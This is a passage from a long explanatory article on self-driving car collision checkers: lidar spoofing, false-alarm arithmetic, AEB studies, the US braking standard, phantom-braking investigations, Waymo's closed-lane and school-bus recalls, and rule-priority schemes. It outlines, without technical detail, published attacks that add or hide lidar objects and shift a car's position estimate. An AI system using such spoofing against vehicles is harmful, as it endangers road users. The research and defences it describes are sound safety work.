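So far the common causes have been accidental, but someone could also interfere with a car's sensors on purpose. They could keep the car from detecting a real object, so that the collision rule doesn't act, or make it detect an object that isn't there, so that the rule may make the car brake unnecessarily.

Researchers have shown that attacks on lidar can add false objects and hide real ones. *ATLAS* (2026), a collection of simulated attacks for testing perception software, includes both kinds. It notes that ordinary cybersecurity defences struggle to detect such interference. These defences look for intruders in the software or the network, but in these attacks the software is intact and the sensor supplies false measurements.

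Interference can also cause a car to miscalculate its own position. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) showed that false lidar measurements could shift a vehicle's position estimate even in cities and buildings, where many distinctive features normally help it locate itself. A checker that uses a map to find the lane or the edge of the road would then test each trajectory against the wrong part of the map. It could detect every nearby object correctly and still approve a path that leaves the road.

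Multiple sensors make an attack harder but not impossible. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) covers research in which one attack deceived both cameras and lidar. It also describes attacks on planning software that made a car brake suddenly or give up a lane change, so an attacker can disrupt a journey without causing a collision.

These experiments show what researchers who know the equipment well can do. They don't show how often anyone attempts such attacks on public roads, and for most journeys rain and parked vans are probably a greater danger. But the usual risk estimates treat failures as chance events, while an attacker can cause one when it will do the most damage.

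Most defences check for inconsistencies. Objects don't normally appear from nowhere or vanish in the middle of a road, so software can compare each new measurement with the previous ones. It can also check whether the raw signal has the characteristics of a real reflection, or whether another sensor also detects the object. Nagata and colleagues propose protecting the car's position estimate with motion sensors that many vehicles already carry. If the lidar indicates that the car has jumped sideways but the motion sensors don't register that movement, the software can stop relying on the lidar. In their tests, this method detected the interference accurately and reduced the resulting position error.

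Cross-checking between sensors assumes that they rarely disagree unless someone is interfering with them, a weakness that *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) identifies. Cameras and lidar have different blind spots and overlap least at a distance, so they are bound to disagree at times in ordinary driving. Software that treats every disagreement as an attack may ignore a real pedestrian whom only the lidar has detected.

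A developer who uses two detection systems has to decide what the car should do when only one of them detects an obstacle. Suppose the systems are independent, and each misses 1 hazard in 1,000 and raises one false alarm every 1,000 hours. If either can make the car brake, the car misses 1 hazard in 1,000,000 but brakes needlessly about every 500 hours. If both have to agree, needless braking almost disappears, but the car misses about 1 hazard in 500, twice as many as with one system alone.

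An attacker who can deceive one sensor can exploit either choice. Faking an object stops a car whose rule brakes when either sensor detects something, and hiding a real object disables a rule that needs both sensors to agree. A sensible compromise is to slow down when one sensor detects something and brake hard only if the other confirms it or a collision is close. In the Tempe crash, the car would have started slowing when the radar and lidar first disagreed about what was crossing the road, more than five seconds before the impact.

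## What a needless override costs

A car that slows down whenever one of its sensors detects something will often slow down for nothing. Any fixed override sensitive enough to catch rare hazards has this problem, and hard braking can itself cause a crash. Needless stops can also outnumber real emergencies many times over. The usual defense of overrides, that a needless stop annoys people while a missed pedestrian may die, is a good one for a single case but doesn't account for this difference in frequency.

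### Why most activations can be false

Suppose a car needs its checker once every 100,000 miles. The checker catches 99% of these emergencies, but it also brakes needlessly once every 10,000 miles. Over 10 million miles, it catches 99 of 100 emergencies and brakes needlessly 1,000 times, so about 91% of its 1,099 activations are false.

This checker is decent, since many drivers would get a false alarm only about once a year. Most of its activations are still false because real emergencies are so rare. To make even half of them genuine, engineers would have to cut false alarms to about a tenth of their current rate.

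Even if 91% of its stops are needless, the checker can still do more good than harm. That depends on how often a needless stop causes a crash as serious as those the checker prevents. If one in 1,000 does, the checker prevents 99 crashes for each one it causes. If one in ten does, it causes 100 crashes for every 99 it prevents, and the car would be slightly safer without it.

Engineers can trade misses for false alarms by moving the threshold at which the checker brakes. Suppose the checker gives a danger score to everything it detects, and that in 10 million miles the car passes 100,000 harmless things that might look dangerous, such as shadows, signs and parked cars on bends. The scores of harmless things form one bell curve and those of real hazards form another of equal width, far enough apart to produce the numbers above. Each row of the table moves the threshold by half a standard deviation,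 a measure of the width of the curves.

| Threshold | Hazards missed, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of activations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much lower | 0.04 | 9,200 | 99% |
| Lower | 0.2 | 3,400 | 97% |
| Original | 1 | 1,000 | 91% |
| Higher | 3.4 | 240 | 71% |
| Much higher | 9.2 | 44 | 33% |

If one false alarm in 1,000 causes a crash, the original threshold is the best of the five because misses and false alarms together cause two crashes, compared with 3.6 at the next setting in either direction. If only one false alarm in 100,000 causes a crash, the lowest threshold is best, even though 99% of its activations are false. Choosing the threshold well therefore requires knowing how dangerous a needless stop is. Better perception moves the two curves apart, which is the only way to reduce both misses and false alarms at once.

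### What automatic emergency braking prevents

AEB is the best-measured simple override, because millions of cars have it and millions of otherwise similar cars don't. The largest recent study of injuries is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) by PARTS, a partnership between car manufacturers and NHTSA that is run by the research non-profit MITRE. The study matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police crash reports from 16 states.

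The researchers didn't know how far each car had travelled, so they estimated exposure to traffic from how often other vehicles hit the cars from behind, which the cars' own AEB shouldn't affect. They compared this with how often the cars hit the vehicle ahead, which AEB should prevent. If, for every 1,000 times they were hit from behind, cars without AEB hit the vehicle ahead 1,000 times and cars with AEB did so 500 times, AEB would appear to halve these crashes. The study also adjusted for conditions such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

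| Type of crash | Reduction with AEB | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle ahead, all crashes | 49.1% | 48.5 to 49.7% |
| The same, with moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8 to 56.8% |
| The same, with fatal or serious injury | 41.8% | 36.2 to 46.9% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar, any injury | 8.5% | 3.6 to 13.2% |
| The same, with fatal or serious injury | 10.0% | 1.5 to 17.8% |

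The last two rows are for pedestrian AEB, which not every car with AEB has.

Halving rear-end crashes is a large benefit for such a simple function, and the reduction has grown in newer cars, from 45.5% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6% for 2021 to 2023. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found a 39% reduction for cars with both automatic emergency braking (AEB) and a collision warning, according to Work Truck's *Automatic Braking Cutting Rear-End Crashes* (2016).

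The result for pedestrians is much weaker, and the true figure could be below 4%. AEB also prevents a smaller share of the worst rear-end crashes, which PARTS suggests may be because they often involve high speeds or impaired drivers. The benefit was also smaller in bad weather and on poor road surfaces. For pedestrian AEB, the study found no significant difference between conditions such as daylight and darkness, but it may have included too few crashes to detect one.

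PARTS knew which cars were built with AEB, but not whether it was on at the time of the crash. If some drivers had switched it off, AEB is more effective when it is on than these figures suggest.

The choice of comparison crash also means that harm from false alarms would make AEB look better. When a car brakes needlessly and the car behind hits it, the study counts that crash as a sign of exposure to traffic. In the example above, suppose needless braking caused 10% more hits from behind in cars with AEB. They would then have 500 crashes into the vehicle ahead for every 1,100 hits from behind, and AEB would appear to prevent 55% of crashes instead of 50%. PARTS defends its choice by citing research that compared it with actual miles travelled, and needless braking would have to cause many crashes to change the result much. Still, the study can't show how much harm needless braking does.

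Insurance claims give a broader measure because they cover damage from many types of crash. The IIHS's sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, studied Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes its comparison of six bundles of safety features and four stand-alone systems. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that cars with AEB alone had 13% fewer property damage claims. That is far below 49%, but AEB does little to prevent many of the crashes behind such claims, such as scrapes in car parks. CollisionWeek reports a reduction of up to 39% for the bundles, though the average claim cost more, partly because sensors are expensive to replace.

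### The US standard and its false-activation tests

The US standard for automatic emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), would require much more than most current systems can do. A car would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph. It would also have to brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at speeds up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian. National Law Review reports that NHTSA estimated the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

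Two tests in NHTSA's final rule check for false alarms. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover trenches during roadworks. The plate reflects radar strongly. In the other, the car drives between two parked cars. The car travels at 50 mph in both tests and fails if AEB adds 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more of braking.

These tests rule out two known mistakes but can't measure how often a car brakes needlessly. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than once every 10,000 miles, a developer would need about 30,000 miles of varied driving without one. The tests also leave out many known triggers. Truck drivers who commented on a proposed AEB rule for heavy trucks mentioned bridge shadows and guardrails on curves, according to *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line.

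Manufacturers argue that the demanding speed requirements will cause false alarms. Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024) lists Honda, Nissan, Stellantis, Volkswagen and the parts supplier Bosch among the objectors. They have an interest in a weaker standard, but the physics partly supports them. At 62 mph, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² has to start braking 1.7 seconds before it would hit a stationary vehicle, compared with 0.9 seconds at 31 mph. A driver who means to change lanes may not have started to steer that early, so the car would brake for a crash the driver was about to avoid.

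The standard is in force, but manufacturers don't have to comply yet. NHTSA's press release of 24 November 2026 is headlined *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but the extension is only a proposal, with 60 days for public comment. Until NHTSA finalizes the two-year delay, the deadline remains 1 September 2029 for most manufacturers and a year later for small ones. NHTSA also asked for data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected braking, so it hasn't settled how many needless stops the standard would cause. The manufacturers' lawsuit has been on hold since February 2025.

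### Needless braking in Teslas and Cruise robotaxis

In February 2022, NHTSA opened the best-known American investigation of needless braking after receiving 354 complaints about Tesla Model 3s and Model Ys from 2021 and 2022 (NHTSA, 2022). Drivers said the cars braked suddenly at motorway speeds with nothing in the way, sometimes repeatedly on the same trip.

NHTSA (2026) closed the investigation, which by then covered 695,000 cars, on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. NHTSA had received 1,182 complaints, and Tesla's records brought the total to about 25,900 incidents. None involved a crash or an injury. The car typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, often in sunshine on a road with shadows, and the driver usually pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown.

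Some of the data matched Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla changed the software in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case, citing the low demonstrated hazard, but said that closing it was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

NHTSA attributes the braking in these incidents to Tesla's cruise control, Autopilot and FSD, and describes it as separate from AEB. The incidents therefore aren't evidence against emergency overrides, though people often cite them that way. Ordinary driving software can also brake for a shadow, so removing the override wouldn't eliminate phantom braking.

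The record also doesn't show that needless braking is harmless. The speed lost matters a great deal to the driver behind. If that driver brakes just as hard after a delay, the gap between the cars shrinks by

speed lost × delay

If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, a car that suddenly loses 15 mph (6.7 m/s) shortens the gap between them by 10 m. A sudden, complete stop from 30 m/s shortens it by 45 m, which is more than many drivers leave. Most of the Tesla incidents were brief slowdowns, and a person in the car could end them.

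A driverless robotaxi has no one to press the accelerator. In December 2022, after three crashes that injured two people, NHTSA (2022) began investigating whether Cruise's robotaxis braked too hard or became stuck in traffic. Insurance Journal (2024) describes all three as rear-end crashes.

In August 2024 Cruise recalled all 1,194 of its robotaxis for unexpected braking, and NHTSA closed its investigation. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* says the braking could lead someone following closely to hit the robotaxi from behind. ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise* reports that NHTSA had analysed 7,632 reports of hard braking and found ten crashes, with four injuries. Cruise did not think a recall was necessary but agreed to one to resolve the matter. Its software updates changed perception, prediction and planning.

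Ten crashes in 7,632 reports is about one in 760, close to the one in 1,000 used in the threshold example. The comparison is loose because some of the reported hard braking may have been necessary. But together with the Tesla figures, this rate suggests that the risk varies widely with how hard the car brakes, where it is and whether someone can intervene.

Hard braking can also make heavy trucks lose control. NHTSA has been investigating false AEB activations in Freightliner trucks since May 2023, after receiving 18 complaints. Some of the trucks stopped completely in their lane. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*, an opinion column, recounts how a false activation on a snowy Michigan road made a driver's truck jackknife and nearly hit the median. This is one driver's account, but the danger it describes wouldn't show up in a study of cars on dry roads.

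### Making false alarms rarer or milder

Engineers can make the checker wait for confirmation before braking. If it receives ten readings a second and requires a hazard to appear in three in a row, an error that lasts for one reading no longer stops the car, though a shadow that looks solid for two seconds still does. The two extra readings take 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 3 m. If the car brakes at 6 m/s² and could only just have stopped in time without the delay, it would now hit the obstacle at 6 m/s. With a one-second wait, like Uber's in Tempe, it would hit at over 13 m/s.

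Graded braking uses the waiting time better because the car brakes gently while the evidence is weak and harder once it is strong. The table compares three ways of stopping from 15 m/s when the checker takes half a second to confirm a hazard. Full braking is 6 m/s² and gentle braking is 3 m/s².

| Response | Distance to stop for a real hazard | Speed lost before a false alarm ends |
|---|---|---|
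| Brake fully at once | 18.75 m | 3 m/s |
| Brake gently, then fully | 22.3 m | 1.5 m/s |
| Wait, then brake fully | 26.25 m | None |

Gentle braking recovers about half the distance lost by waiting. A false alarm shortens the gap to the car behind by a little over 2 m, using the formula for the driver behind with a 1.5-second delay, and this is rarely dangerous. But the car still needs 3.6 m more to stop than it would with full braking, which is enough to hit someone it would otherwise have missed.

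A car can also check for following traffic and brake less hard if someone is close behind. Suppose a van is 10 m behind and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both vehicles brake equally hard, the car can slow by up to about 6.7 m/s before the gap closes. That limit is sensible when the detection is doubtful, but it would be terrible when a child is clearly in the road, because being hit from behind at moderate speed is usually much less serious than running over a pedestrian. RSS doesn't require the front car to make this trade-off, because it makes the rear driver responsible for the gap.

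Checking behind the car also makes the checker more complicated, so it loses some of the simplicity that makes it possible to verify. It needs rear perception, and if it falsely detects a van behind, it could brake less hard for a real pedestrian ahead.

Needless braking should cause fewer rear-end crashes as more following cars have AEB. IIHS research from September 2025, reported by CollisionWeek, found that AEB reduces the rear-end crashes that happen when drivers brake suddenly for red-light cameras. It should also help when the car in front brakes for a shadow.

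The fourth approach is to intervene earlier and more lightly. A car passing a row of parked vans might slow from 15 to 12 m/s before anyone appears. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², it would then need 18 m to stop instead of 26.25 m. If the row is 200 m long, slowing adds about three seconds to the trip. Drivers behind should have no trouble adjusting to such a gradual change.

The car then intervenes far more often, and nearly always needlessly, because most parked vans hide nobody. A checker that intervenes this often on every street makes the car slow, as Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' guard did. The planner is therefore better suited to early caution, because it already weighs progress against risk. The checker can then reserve hard braking for cases with strong evidence.

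### When the planner needs less help

A learned planner that anticipates danger should have fewer emergencies and fewer false alarms of some kinds. If it leaves more room around parked cars and slows before bends, the checker has fewer chances to mistake a close pass for a collision. Better driving doesn't prevent false alarms set off by a steel plate or a shadow, because these look the same either way.

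In Tesla's figures, AEB activated 74 to 84% less often per mile under FSD than in manual driving, which suggests that driving style matters. If nine in ten activations were false and the planner did not affect the false ones, the reduction could not exceed about 10%. Either false alarms make up a smaller share of Tesla's activations, or calmer driving prevents many false alarms. Drivers may also use FSD in easier conditions, which could explain part of the drop.

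A better planner makes the override less useful, but the override does just as much harm unless false alarms become rarer. The next table uses the checker from the first example, which raises 1,000 false alarms in 10 million miles, one of which causes a crash. It assumes that every emergency the checker misses ends in a crash. The last column gives the amount of driving needed to meet 300 real emergencies. A checker has to handle about that many without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that it catches at least 99% of emergencies.

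| One real emergency every | Crashes prevented in 10 million miles | Crashes caused | Miles needed for 300 emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | 99 | 1 | 30 million |
| 1 million miles | 9.9 | 1 | 300 million |
| 10 million miles | 1 | 1 | 3 billion |

In the bottom row, the override causes about as many crashes as it prevents. It might still be worth keeping, because the crashes it prevents may be fatal, while those it causes may only dent a bumper. But engineers who improve a planner should also review its override, and probably raise the threshold for hard braking or soften the response to weak evidence. Otherwise, the better planner won't reliably reduce the harm from needless overrides.

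Testing the checker gets harder as the planner improves. Engineers can still measure false alarms by running the checker on ordinary drives, disconnected from the brakes, and reviewing each time it would have braked. But real emergencies become too rare to collect on the road, so engineers have to stage them, simulate them or pair the checker with a worse planner. Results from a worse planner may not carry over, because a good planner's remaining errors are more likely to come from strange scenes that also confuse the checker. A checker that catches 99% of a weak planner's mistakes may catch a much smaller share of a good one's.

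## Whether avoiding collisions is enough for safe driving

Critics' third objection to collision rules, after late detection and needless braking, is that a car can endanger people without hitting anything. For example, it can drive at full speed through roadworks or into an area where a fire crew is working. A checker would approve some driving like this even if it never missed a hazard and never braked needlessly. Critics also say that a car sometimes endangers people because its software puts avoiding collisions first.

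Although most traffic rules exist to prevent collisions, a collision-avoidance rule doesn't fully replace them. It covers only what the car has detected or been told to assume, and only for the next few seconds, while traffic rules often protect against dangers that nobody can see yet.

Suppose a car travelling at 25 m/s (56 mph) enters a lane that a road crew has closed with cones. The lane looks empty, so every trajectory along it passes a collision test. A worker then steps out from behind a parked lorry 30 m ahead. With the half-second delay and 6 m/s² braking of the earlier examples, the car needs about 65 m to stop, and it hits him at about 20 m/s. The cones marked the danger well before he came into view. RSS would make the car slow down enough only if its assumptions changed at the first cone, since drivers on an open freeway don't expect people on foot.

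### Waymo in closed freeway lanes

Waymo started running its robotaxis on freeways in November 2025, first in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. A year later the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from every freeway in the state.

In six events on two days in April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed on 17 June. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made the cars better at noticing closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones of an adjacent closed lane and into active roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles.

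Waymo told the regulator that its software had entered the lanes by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", by not recognising the roadworks, or both. Not recognising roadworks is an ordinary perception failure. The first cause is unusual, because the software may have detected the roadworks and driven into them anyway, giving more weight to avoiding something else on the freeway. Waymo didn't identify the other hazards.

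It also did not specify how many of the seven cars made each mistake. But when Waymo updated its filing with NHTSA on 2 July, it listed software changes that "more appropriately prioritize construction zones over other freeway hazards", improve recognition of work zones, and lower the car's speed when the software detects a possible work zone. Waymo is unlikely to have changed the priorities if recognition had been the only fault. The change is therefore good evidence that the earlier priorities contributed to the May entries, but no evidence that they contributed to the Phoenix ones.

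Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo in May when it drove through a construction zone. He told CBS News that there were signs, lights and police in the distance, "and it sped up" (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). He thought they were going to die. The car eventually left the freeway and pulled over in a residential neighbourhood.

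Waymo reported that its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June and that every driverless car had the new software by 29 June. An article reposted by Freedom Bunker (2026) says the return began in Phoenix on 29 July. Both accounts could be right if Waymo drove without passengers at first, but neither source explains the difference.

The entries resumed in the autumn. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's later recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three Waymos drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, California Highway Patrol cars were holding back all the traffic behind them so that debris could be cleared. A Waymo tried to get past them and briefly went onto the shoulder.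 An officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

Waymo hasn't explained the car's behaviour on Interstate 280, but a rule against collisions doesn't require a car to stay behind a traffic break. A car following only that rule would treat the patrol cars as slow vehicles with free space beside them.

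On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from carrying passengers or testing without a driver on California freeways until the company demonstrates "effective corrective actions". The department found that the cars pose an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they keep entering active construction zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present". It noted that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over those in May. Waymo replied that the Route 101 entries "did not involve any injuries or collisions" (The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). It also took its driverless cars off freeways in its other markets, which the order didn't require.

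On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo has not finished a remedy for this problem, so its cars are staying off freeways for now. The other recall concerns junctions where police direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of him, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November.

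The public accounts of the closed-lane recall don't establish whether the cars entered closed lanes in the autumn because of wrong priorities, poor recognition or something new. It is therefore too early to conclude that Waymo reordered its priorities and the reordering failed. Waymo says its validation layer checks trajectories against traffic laws, so either that layer lacked the information that the lanes were closed or it approved the trajectories anyway. A rule against entering closed lanes, like a rule against collisions, depends on perception.

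### What a record without collisions shows

Waymo's reply to the DMV is true as far as anyone outside the company can tell, and it matters that the cars hit no one. But it is weak evidence that the entries were safe. Waymo reported no collisions in the eleven incidents of October and November. If each incident had carried a 1% risk of a collision, there would have been about a 90% chance of no collisions in all eleven. Even with a 24% risk, there would have been about a 5% chance. A 1% risk of hitting a road worker is already far too high, and eleven incidents are too few to distinguish it from zero.

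Other people may also be partly responsible for the absence of a crash. On Interstate 280, several police officers had to use their cruisers to stop the car from getting past. In a crash count, that outcome is the same as if the car had waited in line.

Waymo can fairly answer that human drivers enter work zones too, and that its cars should be judged on their whole record, which it says is much better than that of human drivers. A regulator could accept that record and still forbid one kind of driving, as the DMV did while letting Waymo keep operating on surface streets. In its order, the DMV treated exposing workers to fast traffic as a hazard even without an injury. That seems right when a whole fleet shares a fault, because the software may repeat the mistake wherever the same conditions arise, as it did in seven cars on one day in May.

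### School buses, floods and smoke

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or began to stop, then drove on while the lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers a recall of 3,067 vehicles, gives Waymo's explanation. The cars' software includes features that keep them from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. While a car was waiting, the software sometimes classified it as impeding the bus and drove it on to clear the way.

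Those features had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour, which appeared only after a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The prediction error triggered a courtesy rule, which then took priority over the duty to stay put. Engineers who had tested each rule separately could easily have missed the problem.

Waymo reported 12 citations and no collisions. It conceded that driving past a stopped bus may be riskier than waiting, but added that the sensors and software for avoiding people "remained fully functional" as the cars went by. This argument relies on collision avoidance alone, and it is weak near a school bus because a child can run out too close for a car to stop. Suppose a car passes the bus at 7 m/s (16 mph) and a child runs out from in front of the bus, 5 m ahead of the car. After the half-second delay,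 the car has only 1.5 m left to brake and hits the child at about 5.6 m/s, a collision it would have avoided by waiting.

The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 illegal passes. In one, a Waymo drove by moments after a student had crossed in front of it and "while the student was still in the road", according to the district's letter, quoted by Michigan Public (2025). Waymo's update stops the software from ranking the courtesy rule above the duty to wait. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked, because most of the violations it knew of came after Waymo said it had installed the update.

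Water is a different problem because it isn't an obstacle in the usual sense. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places the event in San Antonio. Waymo's recall covers 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

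Slowing is sensible for a puddle like Elluswamy's, which a car can drive through or steer around, but it doesn't help in water deep enough to float the car. A puddle and deep water may look alike from the driver's seat. Waymo's interim remedy was to use weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when flooding was likely, so that they wouldn't have to tell the two apart. The restrictions didn't solve the problem, and in May Waymo had to pause service in Georgia and Texas when its cars entered flooded streets.

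In July 2026, Zoox recalled its whole fleet of 105 robotaxis because one had missed thick smoke in Las Vegas and driven in among the crews fighting a fire, The Next Web reports. Zoox's separate collision checker, which has its own perception, didn't keep the car out. It may have missed the smoke too, or it may have found a clear path through the scene and so not intervened. A fire scene is dangerous to enter even when there is room to drive through it, and a robotaxi parked across a hose or in front of a fire engine can delay a rescue without hitting anything.

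### Ranking the rules

If avoiding collisions isn't enough, the software needs other rules too, and some of them will conflict. Aptiv, an automotive supplier, gives two examples: a car may have to stop at a green light for someone crossing illegally, or cross a solid line to get around a double-parked truck. The company argues that a car has to break some rules to be safe, and that engineers should encode which rules take priority.

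Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a self-driving company that Aptiv had bought, express driving rules mathematically in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). They define a rule as a function that gives every possible outcome a score of zero or more. Zero means the car kept the rule, and a higher score means a worse breach. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x scores worse, x scores better on some rule of higher priority.

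The order can be partial, so the developers don't have to rank every pair of rules. If they do rank all the rules, the better outcome is the one that does better on the top rule. If two outcomes tie on that rule, they are compared on the next one, and so on.

A car on a freeway might approach a broken-down van that sticks slightly into the car's lane. The next lane is closed for roadworks and looks empty. The car can squeeze past the van or drive between the cones into the closed lane.

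| Rule, highest priority first | Measure of the breach | Squeeze past the van | Drive between the cones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 1 m from everything | Shortfall in clearance | 2 cm | 0 |
| Stay out of closed lanes | Distance driven in them | 0 | 300 m |
| Keep up with traffic | Time lost | 2 s | 0 |

Under strict ranking, the car drives between the cones because that trajectory is 2 cm better on a higher-priority rule, even though it is worse on the closed-lane rule. The car would make the same choice even if it had to drive 3 km past workers, or if the 2 cm were only noise in the sensor data. Lower-priority rules affect the choice only when trajectories tie exactly on the higher-priority ones, and measured distances are almost never exactly equal.

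Waymo hasn't published how its software ranks hazards, and much of that software is learned, so the example may not match what happened on 18 May. But it shows how putting collision avoidance first, which sounds sensible, can send a car into roadworks.

Swapping the first two rules would fix this case, but if a motorcyclist had fallen in the open lane, the car would run him over rather than drive 10 m behind the cones. Splitting the top rule would work better, with not hitting anyone first, staying out of closed lanes second and keeping a full metre of clearance third. The car would then squeeze past the van and swerve around the motorcyclist.

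That works as long as it is certain whether a trajectory will hit someone, but in practice the planner can only estimate the probability. If it estimated a collision risk of 11 in a billion for squeezing past the van and 10 in a billion for driving between the cones, the top rule would again send the car into the roadworks.

Engineers can add a tolerance so that trivial differences don't count, but the obvious version has a flaw. Suppose the software treats the clearances of two trajectories as equal if they differ by 5 cm or less, and then compares the distance driven in the closed lane.

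| Trajectory | Shortfall in clearance | Distance in the closed lane |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 cm | 300 m |
| Q | 4 cm | 200 m |
| R | 8 cm | 100 m |

Q beats P because they tie on clearance and Q spends less time in the closed lane. R beats Q for the same reason. But P beats R because R has 8 cm less clearance, which is too large a difference to ignore. Every option loses to another, so the choice depends on the order in which the software compares them. Counting any shortfall under 5 cm as zero avoids this cycle, since each trajectory then has one fixed score. However, a shortfall of 4.9 cm is then ignored, while one of 5.1 cm can outweigh any distance behind the cones.

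The main alternative to strict ranking is to weight the rules. Suppose the car gets 10 penalty points for each centimetre of lost clearance and 1 for each metre it drives in the closed lane. Squeezing past the van with 2 cm too little clearance adds 20 points, while driving 300 m between the cones adds 300, so the car stays in its lane, as most people would want. But ramming the van, a shortfall of 100 cm, adds only 1,000 points, so the car would do that to avoid driving 1.1 km in the closed lane. Engineers can add a much larger penalty for contact, but then they are setting penalties and thresholds, as they would for a learned policy. Strict ranking avoids the need to choose those numbers, but the car will then break lower rules to any extent to prevent even a tiny violation of the top one.

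Combining strict priorities with weights is probably the most defensible arrangement. A few strict levels, widely separated in seriousness, can keep comfort from ever outweighing a person's safety, while weights and tolerances settle small differences within each level. A written ranking also has an advantage that Elluswamy doesn't address in his objection to codifying human values, which is that people can find and dispute errors in the order. Waymo could name a mistaken priority in its filing, and the regulator could read it.

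### When every option ends in a collision

Sometimes every possible trajectory leads to a collision. A rule that only prohibits collisions then gives every option the same score, so the choice depends on the next rule.

If a car's top rule covers only whether a collision happens, the car may brake too gently when it can't avoid one. In the example based on Zoox's patent, a pedestrian appeared 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s. Hard braking cut the impact speed to 5.7 m/s, while gentle braking at 3 m/s² would cut it only to 12.4 m/s. Both end in a collision, so they are equal under the top rule, and a comfort rule beneath it would make the car brake gently. Uber's software in Tempe had a related flaw, because its designers had not let it brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

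The top rule therefore has to measure how bad a collision is, and a measure chosen for convenience can rank collisions wrongly. Suppose a car can either brake in its lane and hit the back of a stationary car at 8 m/s, or swerve and hit a cyclist at 5 m/s. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so a rule based on it would score braking at 64 and swerving at 25, and favor the swerve. A measure based on likely injuries would keep the car in its lane, because a steel body, seat belts and airbags protect the people in the other car, while the cyclist has at most a helmet.

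Estimating injuries involves probability, which raises the question of who should bear the risk. The old Google patent gives demonstration figures of 20,000 for the harm from a head-on crash and 100,000 for hitting a pedestrian. Suppose a car coming the wrong way is certain to hit a robotaxi unless the robotaxi swerves onto the pavement, where it might hit someone. If the chance of hitting a pedestrian is 15%, the expected harm from swerving is 15,000, so the robotaxi swerves. Above 20%, it stays in its lane. A strict rule that protected pedestrians first would make it accept the head-on crash even if the chance of hitting someone on the pavement were one in 10,000. Many people would object to both answers, because the first moves danger from passengers to a bystander and the second may kill the passengers to avoid a tiny risk to a pedestrian.

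RSS largely avoids the comparison by relying on blame. The robotaxi makes its proper response by braking in its lane, and the driver on the wrong side of the road is responsible for any collision. This response is predictable, which helps everyone nearby, but it doesn't depend on who would get hurt.

A simple default is also more practical because ranking injuries finely requires knowing what each object is, which the perception system is least likely to have determined in the last second before a crash. In Tempe, the software repeatedly changed its classification of the woman in under six seconds. A car that used those classifications to choose whom to hit might have changed its choice each time. Braking hard in lane is reasonable unless another option is so much better that it would still be the better choice if the classification were wrong.

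### After the impact

An autonomous car can also injure people by what it does after a collision. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, for example, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

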